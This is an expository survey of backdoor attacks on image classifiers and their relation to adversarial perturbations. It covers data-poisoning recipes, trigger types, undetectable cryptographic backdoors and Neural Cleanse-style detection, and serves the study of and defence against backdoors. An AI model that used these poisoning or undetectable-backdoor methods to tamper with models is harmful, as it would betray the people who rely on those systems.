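# Backdoor target classes as attractors for adversarial perturbations

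## Backdoors, adversarial perturbations and the distance to a class

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model assigns a label the attacker chose to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, and classifies all other inputs as usual. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a trained model, that makes the model misclassify that input. Researchers have mostly treated the two as separate problems because an attacker inserts a backdoor during training but needs no access to training to compute an adversarial perturbation.

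Suppose a backdoor has taught a network to label any image containing one small pattern "airplane", whatever else the image shows. Other small changes may then also move images into that class unusually easily, including adversarial perturbations that look nothing like the attacker's pattern. A family of defences relies on this by searching a suspect model for the smallest change that pushes images into each class, and treating a class that is much too easy to reach as the sign of a backdoor. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the definitions below use images.

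### From scores to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The network turns that list into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the scores of an image x, F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities, and C(x) for the label, which is the class i with the largest F(x)ᵢ.

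Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the largest score determines the label. This divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label, separated by decision boundaries where the top two scores tie. The distance from an image to a class is the size of the smallest change that moves the image into that class's region.

Training determines where the boundaries between classes lie. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions on a set of training images disagree with the supplied labels. A poisoner exploits the fact that the algorithm does not check whether those labels are correct.

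### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most later work follows the recipe in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, relabels the copies as desired, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. To fit this data, the network has to classify ordinary images correctly and also give images with the trigger the attacker's labels.

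Their simplest test used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different digit chosen by the attacker. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. A buyer who checks the model only on clean images would see nothing wrong. In a test on a traffic-sign detector, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused the detector to misclassify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

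They also found that the digit classifier had filters in its first layer devoted to the trigger, and that the traffic-sign detector had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor has its own filters or neurons, a perturbation other than the trigger might also activate them.

The target class is the label that a backdoored model gives to triggered inputs. Most experiments use an "all-to-one" attack, which has the same target class for every input. Gu and colleagues also trained an "all-to-all" version, in which the model classifies a triggered image of digit i as i + 1, so the triggered images don't all end up in one class.

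The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Researchers often use 10%, though an attacker may need far less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a working backdoor in a face-recognition system with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 clean ones. But at a low rate, a model may learn the backdoor only partly. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which split an image into square pieces and process them together. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger worked only 40 to 70% of the time in some of their models.

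That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Without the restriction to other classes, a useless trigger would score about 10% on ten equally common classes, because of the images that already belonged to the target class. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, pair the measure with accuracy on clean data, which in a successful attack should be close to that of an unpoisoned model. Attack success rate also applies to adversarial perturbations aimed at a class, so it can be used to compare a trigger directly with a perturbation found by search.

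### Four triggers that recur

The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch that overwrites a few pixels in the same place on every image. The Blended trigger of Chen and colleagues mixes the whole image x with a fixed key picture k, such as a cartoon of Hello Kitty, to give αk + (1 − α)x, where a small α makes the key faint. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image slightly with one fixed, smooth warp. The Input-Aware attack (Nguyen and Tran, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020) uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each image.

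The patch and the blend come close to pasting the same thing on every picture. A warp applies the same transformation each time, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the picture. Plain sky hardly changes, while a sharp edge changes a good deal. Nguyen and Tran found that with ordinary poisoning, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, they added training images with other, random warps and correct labels, which forced the network to recognise the one warp they had chosen.

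The Input-Aware attack also trains the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different image. In Nguyen and Tran's models, the backdoor worked on nearly every image that carried its own trigger. When an image carried another image's trigger, the models still labelled it correctly at rates from 88% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, to 97% on a set of traffic signs. A defender facing such a backdoor may have no single trained pattern to find.

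### Adversarial perturbations, for one image or for all

An adversarial attack starts from a trained model and an image it classifies correctly. A targeted attack searches for a nearby image that gets one chosen label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result. If a backdoor has moved its target class closer to the image than the other classes, an untargeted attack should therefore tend to end up in that class.

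The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued is about as strong as an attack can be if it relies only on gradients. A gradient in this setting lists, for each pixel value, how the loss would respond to a slight increase. At each step PGD computes the gradient, shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss on the correct label, and pulls the result back if it has strayed outside the permitted distance from the original:

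xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, η is the step size and Π pulls the image back within the size limit. A targeted version lowers the loss on the chosen label instead. The untargeted formula contains only the correct label, so the class the image ends up in depends on the model's boundaries around that image. PGD works within a fixed size limit and does not look for the smallest possible change, so the class it reaches is only a rough guide to which class is nearest.

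PGD normally produces a separate perturbation for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed perturbation that causes misclassification on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) required a UAP to stay below a set size and change the labels of at least a set fraction of images. They computed one for each of six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 78 to 94% of 50,000 validation images. These networks had no planted backdoor, but in the one the researchers examined most closely, the perturbed images mostly received a few dominant labels. This complicates treating an easily reached class as proof of tampering.

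An attacker can also aim a UAP at a class. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) define the attack success rate as the probability that C(x + δ) = t, where δ is the perturbation and t the target label. They find δ by running PGD to lower the average loss on t over a batch of images, with the same δ added to each. They note that no natural cut-off separates a universal perturbation from one that merely works on many images. The universal distance to a class, the size of the smallest single perturbation that moves inputs from other classes into it, is therefore well defined only for a chosen success rate and measure of size.

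### How a trigger differs from a universal perturbation

A backdoor trigger and a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) are both single changes that work on almost any image, and Gao and colleagues call a UAP a "ghost" backdoor, present even in a clean model. An attacker who controls the training data can choose what the trigger looks like, such as a yellow square, a cartoon or a pair of glasses, and training makes it work. An attacker who wants a UAP for a clean network has to search the network and accept whatever pattern results. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, similarly notes that the backdoor attacker knows the perturbation beforehand, while the adversarial attacker has to obtain it by optimisation against the model. Gao and colleagues add that triggers usually succeed more often than UAPs, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

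A UAP, by contrast, needs no access to training. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern has the same effect as a UAP but requires the attacker to change the model first. In that account, both attacks add a feature to the input that the model treats as predictive of a class, but the adversarial attacker finds this feature already in the model, while the backdoor attacker has to introduce it.

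After training, a backdoor trigger differs from a targeted universal perturbation mostly in its origin. A fixed trigger that is small enough meets the definition of a targeted universal perturbation for the backdoored model. It is still unclear whether the trigger is the only such perturbation, or whether training on it has made similar perturbations work too.

### Three ways to measure a change

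Whether a perturbation is small enough depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Turning a 3 by 3 patch from black to white changes 27 of them by 1. A faint disturbance of the whole image could instead change every value by 8/255, or about 0.03.

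| Change | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch, black to white | 27 | 27 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96 | 1.7 | 0.03 |

The patch is the smaller change in L1, by a factor of more than three, but it is three times larger in L2 and about 32 times larger in L-infinity.

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 is a common choice for PGD, and Karayalçin and colleagues use it in their tests on backdoored models. Under that limit, an attack can change the corner pixels by only about 3% of what this patch requires, so it cannot reproduce the trigger even if the trigger is the shortest route to the target class in L1. A Blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes each value by at most 0.1, only about three times the limit, but its L1 size can reach 307, far more than the patch's. Calling the target class "close" is therefore not very informative without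 specifying the norm, and two experiments that use different norms can give different results for the same model and both be correct.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a backdoor's target class attracts adversarial perturbations may mean that one small perturbation sends nearly all images there, that untargeted attacks tend to end up there, or that the perturbations work by activating the backdoor. These are separate claims. If one small perturbation works for nearly every image, each of those images is near the target class, but an untargeted attack will still lead to another class if that class is nearer. Each image might also have its own small perturbation that reaches the target class, without any single perturbation working for all of them. And a perturbation might reach the target class through the features that ordinary members of that class have, without activating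 the backdoor.

The claim about universal distance comes from *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which describes a trigger as a "shortcut" from every other class's region into the target's. They reasoned that the smallest change that moves all inputs into the target class can be no larger than the trigger, and that it should be far smaller than the corresponding change for any other class. The first claim is nearly true by definition, at least for a fixed trigger that works on every input. The second is an empirical hypothesis, because a backdoored model could also have a clean class that is just as easy to reach. Evidence for it would be a much smaller change for the target class than for every other class, measured in the same norm and at the same success rate, with no such gap for that class in a clean model trained the same way.

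Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, claimed that adversarial perturbations of clean images drift toward the backdoor's target class. This can be tested by running an untargeted attack on clean images from outside the target class and counting how many end up in each class. If the wrong labels came up equally often, each would receive about 11% of the images in a ten-class problem and about 1% in a hundred-class problem. Real models produce some wrong labels more often than others, so the better comparison is the share that the same class receives in a model without the backdoor. An excess over that share counts as drift, but it would not show that a single perturbation could move all the images into the target class.

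Testing the claim about mechanism requires evidence from inside the network. Karayalçin and colleagues take pairs of images that are identical except that one carries the trigger, and average the difference between their internal features at a given layer. This average is the backdoor direction, the typical shift that the trigger causes. Adding it to the features of clean images sent an average of 94% of them to the target class across 33 backdoored models, which supports its causal role. An adversarial perturbation also shifts the internal features, and the cosine similarity between the two shifts (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) indicates how closely the perturbation's effect resembles the trigger's. High similarity in the middle layers would support a shared mechanism. It is weaker evidence in the last layers, where images that receive the same label tend to have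 similar features regardless of what led to that label. A more direct test is to remove the backdoor from the model and apply the same perturbations again. If they worked through the backdoor, most of them should stop reaching the target class.

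## What theory says about the distance to the target class

Wang and colleagues combine their two claims about universal distance in a single line. With δ(t) for the universal distance to the target class t and |T| for the size of the trigger, they argue that

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

The left inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the target class, and the right one gives a gap between that class and all the others.

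The trigger is itself a perturbation that reaches the target class, so the bound requires no assumptions about the network or its training. But a trigger that succeeds on 95% of inputs bounds only the distance needed to move 95% of inputs into the target class. Wang and colleagues note that a poorly trained trigger may fail on some classes, and that an attacker may restrict a trigger to certain classes of input.

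In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei proves a counterpart of the bound for single images. Suppose the change that the trigger makes to each image belongs to S, the set of perturbations an adversarial attack may use. Then the share of non-target images that the trigger sends to the target class is at most the share that some perturbation in S causes the model to misclassify, because every successful triggered image is an adversarial example. The inequality is not very informative, since ordinary networks misclassify almost every image under attack anyway. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured an accuracy of 0.01% under PGD for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network.

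Wang and colleagues offer only an intuition for the gap. They reason that an attacker wants to avoid notice, so the trigger should be small, and therefore much smaller than the change any clean class requires. Stealth limits |T| but has no effect on the distances to the other classes. A trigger could be small enough for people to overlook and still be larger than the smallest universal perturbation for some clean class.

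Detection depends on how far the target class's distance falls below those of the clean classes. A defender does not know |T| and can only estimate one distance per class, and some class will always have the smallest. Suppose the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch with an L1 size of 27. The target class stands out if the clean classes lie at distances of around 100, but it may not if they lie between 25 and 40, even though the bound holds equally well in both cases. Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes have no backdoor, since the defender needs clean classes to establish a normal distance.

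### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how poisoning could produce a gap. It gives class i the score wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each pixel value. Suppose an image of class y has a score for y that exceeds its score for the target class t by a margin of 2. Adding a perturbation r to the image reduces the margin by the dot product of r with v = w_t − w_y. The shortest r in the L2 norm that reduces the margin to zero points in the direction of v, and its length is the margin divided by the length of v. This length is the distance to the target class, which is 2 if v has length 1.

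Now suppose the attacker poisons the training data with a trigger in a direction u, at right angles to v and to all the clean images. Training on the poisoned images raises the target's weights along u and lowers those of the other classes. If this adds a component of length 3 along u to the weight difference, the weight difference now has length √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. Clean images have no component along u, so their scores and the margin of 2 do not change. The distance to the target class therefore falls to 2/3.16 ≈ 0.63.

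The shortest perturbation is now 0.2v + 0.6u. About 95% of its length lies along the trigger direction (0.6 out of 0.63), so an attack designed without knowledge of the trigger mostly reproduces it. The attacker can also use the trigger alone. Moving an image 2/3 ≈ 0.67 units along u removes a lead of 2. If poisoning has added the same component to the weight difference for every other class, the same shift works on every input with a lead of 2 or less. In this model, a single perturbation that works on all those inputs is only about 5% longer than the shortest perturbation for one input with a lead of 2.

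The strength of the effect depends on how large a component poisoning adds:

| Component added along the trigger | Distance to the target class | Share of the shortest perturbation along the trigger | Length of trigger needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% | no length works |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 45% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 71% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 95% | 0.67 |

With a component of 0.5, a trigger of length 4 gives a working backdoor, but the target class is only slightly closer than a clean class at distance 2. A clean class whose weight difference had length 2 would be at distance 1, closer than the target class. The bound holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee a gap. Even in a linear model, the gap depends on how strongly training ties the target class to the trigger and on the weights of the other classes.

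The example also relies on a direction along which clean images do not vary. The corner pixel of an MNIST digit comes close, since it is almost always black. Photographs vary along most directions, and a large weight along one of them would push some clean images into the target class, so training on correctly labelled images would tend to keep that weight small. In a deep network, v is replaced by a gradient, which changes from image to image and along the path of the perturbation.

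### How much of the perturbation must lie along the trigger

Mu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for linear models, and Niu and colleagues later restated it with its assumptions set out more fully. The theorem assumes that the classifier is a logistic regression with K classes (linear scores followed by softmax) and that all the clean training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images, all from one class. The model classifies the clean training images perfectly, with a margin τ large enough that a small change to the weights would not alter any label. The adversarial attack has a restricted size limit.

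Let r be the adversarial perturbation and r_P the part of it that lies along the trigger. After dividing the top and bottom of their formula by ℓ|P|², the theorem becomes

|r_P| / |r| ≥ c / √(c² + (1 + s)²)

where c = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and s = √2·K / (ℓ|P|²(exp(τ) + K)).

The term s is always positive and weakens the guarantee. It shrinks as the margin, the number of poisoned images or the size of the trigger increases. With ten classes, a margin of 2 and ℓ|P|² = 1, s is about 0.81 and the guaranteed share is 0.22. With a very large margin, s is close to zero and the guaranteed share rises to 0.414/√(0.414² + 1) ≈ 0.38, which is the upper limit for any margin, trigger or number of poisoned images.

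The theorem supports a weaker claim than Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. It guarantees a share of at least 0.38. A share of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, and at that angle the component perpendicular to the trigger would have 0.92 of the perturbation's length. This is still far better than chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a share of about 0.02. The true share may also be much higher than the guaranteed minimum, as it was in the example above.

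The theorem concerns the direction of the perturbation. It does not give the distance to the target class or compare that class with the others. It also covers only linear models and triggers that add a fixed pattern, whereas Mu and colleagues counted the labels that deep networks, some backdoored with warping triggers, assigned to adversarial images. For deep networks, they conjecture that an adversarial attack tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger.

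### The trapdoor theorem

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues tried to turn the shortcut into a defence. The model's owner plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, so that attackers searching for adversarial perturbations will find it instead of a natural weakness. The owner records the average internal features of images that carry the trapdoor pattern, and flags any later input whose features are too similar to that average. The defence therefore works only if the attackers' inputs have features close to the trapdoor's.

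Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor Δ μ-effective if adding it to any input from outside the target class produces the target label with probability at least 1 − μ. They call an attack A μ-effective on an input x if the altered input A(x) gets the target label with at least that probability. Let g(x) be the features just before the softmax layer. Their theorem is that the attack is μ-effective if the trapdoor is μ-effective and the cosine similarity between g(A(x)) and g(x + Δ) is close to 1.

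The theorem assumes similar features and concludes that the attack will succeed, but the defence depends on the converse, that a successful attack will have similar features. The theorem does not rule out attacks that succeed by giving the image the features of an ordinary member of the target class. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments with six attack methods for that part of their case.

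The remaining claim is close to a statement about continuity. The last layer computes the label from the features, so two inputs with almost the same features should normally get the same label, unless they lie close to a decision boundary. The proof is still loose in places. Shan and colleagues replace high cosine similarity with a small difference between the two feature vectors, but cosine similarity ignores length, so two vectors in the same direction score 1 even if one is ten times as long. They also treat that small difference as independent of the input, and several of their equalities are approximations.

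The step that matters most for the attractor idea comes earlier in the proof, and it does not hold in general. Because x + Δ gets the target label, Shan and colleagues infer that the direction from x towards x + Δ supplies the "major gradient" for reaching that label. But a gradient describes the slope of the loss at x, and the loss could be almost flat there and drop only when most of the pattern is present. They illustrate their intuition with a sketch of the loss in which the trapdoor creates a wide new dip. A search that follows gradients will enter such a dip if the dip's slopes extend as far as the starting image, which depends on how the network has learned the pattern.

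A further theorem covers the case where the owner trains the trapdoor on one set of images and the attacker starts from another. If the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most ρ, the guaranteed minimum success rate of the attack falls from 1 − μ to 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if the trapdoor fails on 3% of the owner's images and ρ = 0.05, the attack would succeed at least 92% of the time. The theorem still requires the premise about similar features.

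### Shifts in feature space

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that many different patterns can activate the same backdoor because they can all shift the network's internal features in the same way. They call these patterns alternative triggers.

In their networks, everything up to the last pooling layer turns an image x into 512 features, φ(x), and a final linear layer turns the features into class scores. Adding the trigger shifts the features of x by some amount d_x. The backdoor direction d is the average of these shifts, here scaled to length 1. The final layer's weights for the target class, w_t, split into a part along d, of size v_t, and a remainder ŵ_t at right angles to it. The trigger therefore changes the target's score by

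w_t·d_x = v_t (d·d_x) + ŵ_t·d_x

To conclude from this algebra that the trigger works through the shared direction d, Abad and colleagues need v_t to be large, d·d_x to be large for most images, and the last term to be small.

To support the large v_t, they moved the features of 100 clean images along d by increasing amounts in one CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's displacement, and to nearly 100% at the full displacement. This is good evidence that the direction matters in that network, and it agrees with what Karayalçin and colleagues found when they added the same kind of average shift in vision transformers.

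The condition on d·d_x is an assumption. Abad and colleagues call it "reasonable to expect" that most individual shifts have a large component along the average shift, and that the proportion that do roughly matches the proportion of images on which the trigger works. This is plausible for a fixed patch, but shifts can differ widely and still have a non-zero average. That is a particular concern for the Input-Aware attack, which gives every image its own pattern.

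They also expect the last term to be small because the feature space has many dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. But the trigger's shift and the target's weights are not random, because training adjusted both so that triggered images would get the target label. Part of the trigger's effect could lie along ŵ_t and differ from image to image.

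If all three conditions hold, any change to the image that shifts its features along d will raise the target's score. Abad and colleagues then need to show that changes other than the trigger can produce this shift. They point out that the network compresses its input, so many images lead to similar features. This must be true of a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, because at least 2,560 dimensions of image changes have no effect on the features. Adding any of these changes to the trigger would give a different pattern with the same result, but this argument does not limit the new pattern's size. Real networks are also nonlinear, so a pattern that works on one image may fail on another. Abad and colleagues compute alternative triggers that are specific to each image and leave the search for universal ones to future work.

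They also assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that most small disturbances of a triggered image leave it in the target class. Most slight variations on the trigger therefore work too. Subtracting a small trigger is itself a small disturbance, and it restores the clean image. They argue that this is consistent with robustness because, in a space with many dimensions, nearly all small disturbances can be harmless while a few are not. In the linear example, which has 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.67 would typically change the margin by about 0.04, while the trigger at the same length changes it by 2.

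This argument is better read as an explanation that holds under the conditions above, although Abad and colleagues describe it as a proof that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. They are also inconsistent about what counts as using the backdoor. They first introduce the backdoor region as some part of the feature space that gets the target label, and later define it as all of the feature space that gets that label. Under the wider definition, an image that has come to resemble an ordinary member of the target class is also in the backdoor region, so any successful targeted attack would count as an alternative trigger. Their attack therefore adds a term that rewards movement along d.

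The argument does not determine how far an image must change before its features have moved far enough along d, so the target class could still be far from most images. Abad and colleagues interpret the results of their untargeted attacks this way.

### Short routes that nobody can find

Even if the target class has both the bound and the gap, a defender still has to find the short perturbation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding it can be infeasible for some models. Their attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to take any input and quickly compute a nearby one that gets the opposite label. No polynomial-time algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one without the key.

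One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's label. To use the backdoor, the attacker overwrites the signature part, which could be the input's least significant digits, with a valid signature.

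The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, someone without the key cannot find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even if they can read the model's code. They might, however, notice that the code contains a signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues claim undetectability for this backdoor only against people who can query the model but not inspect it. A small perturbation can move any input to the other label, but no universal perturbation exists because each message needs its own signature.

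Their other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the complete weights and training data. The main one applies to random Fourier features, a method that builds a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer computes cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input, and training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the cosines. The attacker runs this training exactly, on the client's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding the key to an input shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a period, which reverses each cosine's sign. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, which flips the label.

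The backdoor key is a universal perturbation, since the attacker adds the same vector to every input. For inputs with d values, its L2 length is about d^ε, where the attacker can choose ε to be any small positive number. Goldwasser and colleagues put the length of naturally occurring adversarial perturbations at around √d. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the key's length is roughly 2, compared with 55 for natural perturbations.

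Undetectability in this case depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve, such as approximating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. Cryptographers already rely on these problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method for distinguishing the backdoored weights from honest random ones would also solve the lattice problems. Trigger inversion would be such a method if an efficient search reliably found the short perturbation in backdoored networks of this type and found none as short in clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. That construction relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem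 of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

These results are narrower than the paper's title might suggest. In the constructions that withstand full inspection, training never changes the hidden layer. Ordinary training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive it. The classifiers have two classes, and adding the key flips the label in either direction, so there is no single target class for perturbations to drift towards. The attacker also tampers with the random numbers rather than the data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests can pick up traces of the poison. Their theorems therefore do not show that a search must fail on a BadNets-style model. They do rule out a general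 proof, under the same assumptions, that a defender can always find a short route to a class if one exists.

A defender can sometimes block a short route to the target class without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a procedure that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If two inputs are much closer together than the scale of the noise, their averages will be almost equal, even when an attacker built the model. But the defender needs to know roughly how large the attacker's perturbation can be, and more noise makes the predictions less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can also design a backdoor that needs a larger perturbation.

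## Measuring the smallest universal perturbation for each class

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, estimates the universal distance to each class by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. Researchers call this approach trigger inversion, because the pattern found for the target class is an estimate of the hidden trigger. The defender needs the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data.

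### The mask and the pattern

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ contains a colour for every pixel. The mask m contains a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there. Applying the candidate to an image x gives, at each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The pattern's colour replaces the original where m is 1, and the pixel is unchanged where m is 0. A BadNets patch has a mask of ones in one corner and zeros elsewhere, while a Blended trigger's mask has the same small value α everywhere. Gradient descent can adjust the mask gradually because its values can lie between 0 and 1.

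For each class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over the clean images, where f(x′) is the network's output. The loss is low when the network gives t a high probability. The second term is a penalty on the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. A small λ makes it easier to flip many images but allows a larger mask. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t. The search produces one pattern that works on nearly all the images, and the L1 norm of its mask becomes the measured distance to t.

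This norm differs from the L1 size of a change in pixel values. The 3 by 3 patch that changed 27 values by 1 has a mask norm of 9, because the mask has one entry per pixel, not one per colour channel. The norm also doesn't depend on how different the new colour is from the old one. A Blended trigger with α = 0.1 on a 32 by 32 image has a mask norm of about 102, more than ten times the patch's.

The search has to run once for every class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, each run took 14.6 seconds on average, and the full set took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues found that the set of classes with the smallest masks hardly changed after the first ten or so iterations. So they stopped early for most classes and completed the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

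### The anomaly index

The defender also needs a rule for deciding when a mask is too small. Wang and colleagues take the median of the mask norms and calculate how far each norm lies from it. They measure spread as the median of those deviations multiplied by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. They use medians because one very small norm hardly affects them. A class's anomaly index is its deviation divided by the spread, and they flag any class whose norm is below the median and whose index is above 2.

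The code that Wang and colleagues published comes with a backdoored model that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. In their sample run, the median norm is 64.47, the spread is 13.24, and label 33 has a norm of 16.12. Its anomaly index is therefore

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

An index of 2 corresponds to a norm of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24 = 37.99, so label 33 is far below the cut-off. It is also the only class the run flags.

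Wang and colleagues state that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure is too high because the test picks out the smallest of many norms. If 43 clean classes had independent, normally distributed norms, at least one would fall more than two spreads below the median about 63% of the time, so an index only slightly above 2 is weak evidence in a model with many classes. An index of 3.65 is much stronger evidence, since under the same assumptions a norm that low would appear in fewer than 1% of clean models.

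### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. The trigger in these four was a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models with 2,622 classes from an earlier project, the Trojan Attack. Their triggers were each designed to excite particular neurons and covered 7% of the image. All six triggers worked on at least 97% of images.

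The anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every matching clean one. In each backdoored model, the perturbation for the target class had a smaller norm than the one for any other class. This was good early evidence for the gap, although it came from a few models with fixed, fairly conspicuous triggers.

The test also wrongly flagged one clean class in a Trojan Attack model and 23 in the model trained on YouTube Face. A normal distribution would put about 29 of that model's 1,283 classes more than two spreads below the median, so 23 is not surprising in itself. But the clean version of the same model had no class with an index above 2. Either the backdoor also brought some other classes closer, or the spread of the norms differed between the two models.

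The recovered masks were smaller than the attackers' own triggers, in some cases much smaller. For the digit model, the mask norm was 12 and the trigger norm was 16. The corresponding norms were 171 and 576 for one of the face models, and 311 and 3,481 for one of the Trojan Attack models. The target class was therefore closer than the trigger's size, which is only an upper bound on the distance.

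The gap disappeared when the trigger was large enough. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, and the recovered mask grew with it. Beyond 14 by 14, or about 19% of the image, the target class's norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since redirecting inputs to a clean class tends to take a larger pattern when the model has more classes.

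*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied the same search to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across four attacks, the backdoored class had a mask norm of 575 to 4,896, at least 13,000 below the other classes. However, a clean model also showed a gap of about 7,500.

### Searching pair by pair

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on images from every other class, but an attacker may want the trigger to work on only one of them, such as stop signs. In a model with ten equally common classes, that source class supplies about 11% of the images outside the target class. A pattern that flips 99% of those images must also work on the eight classes for which the attacker trained no shortcut. The resulting mask may be as large as the mask for a clean class, even though a very small pattern is enough to flip stop signs. Searching for the smallest pattern separately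 for each pair of source and target classes avoids this problem.

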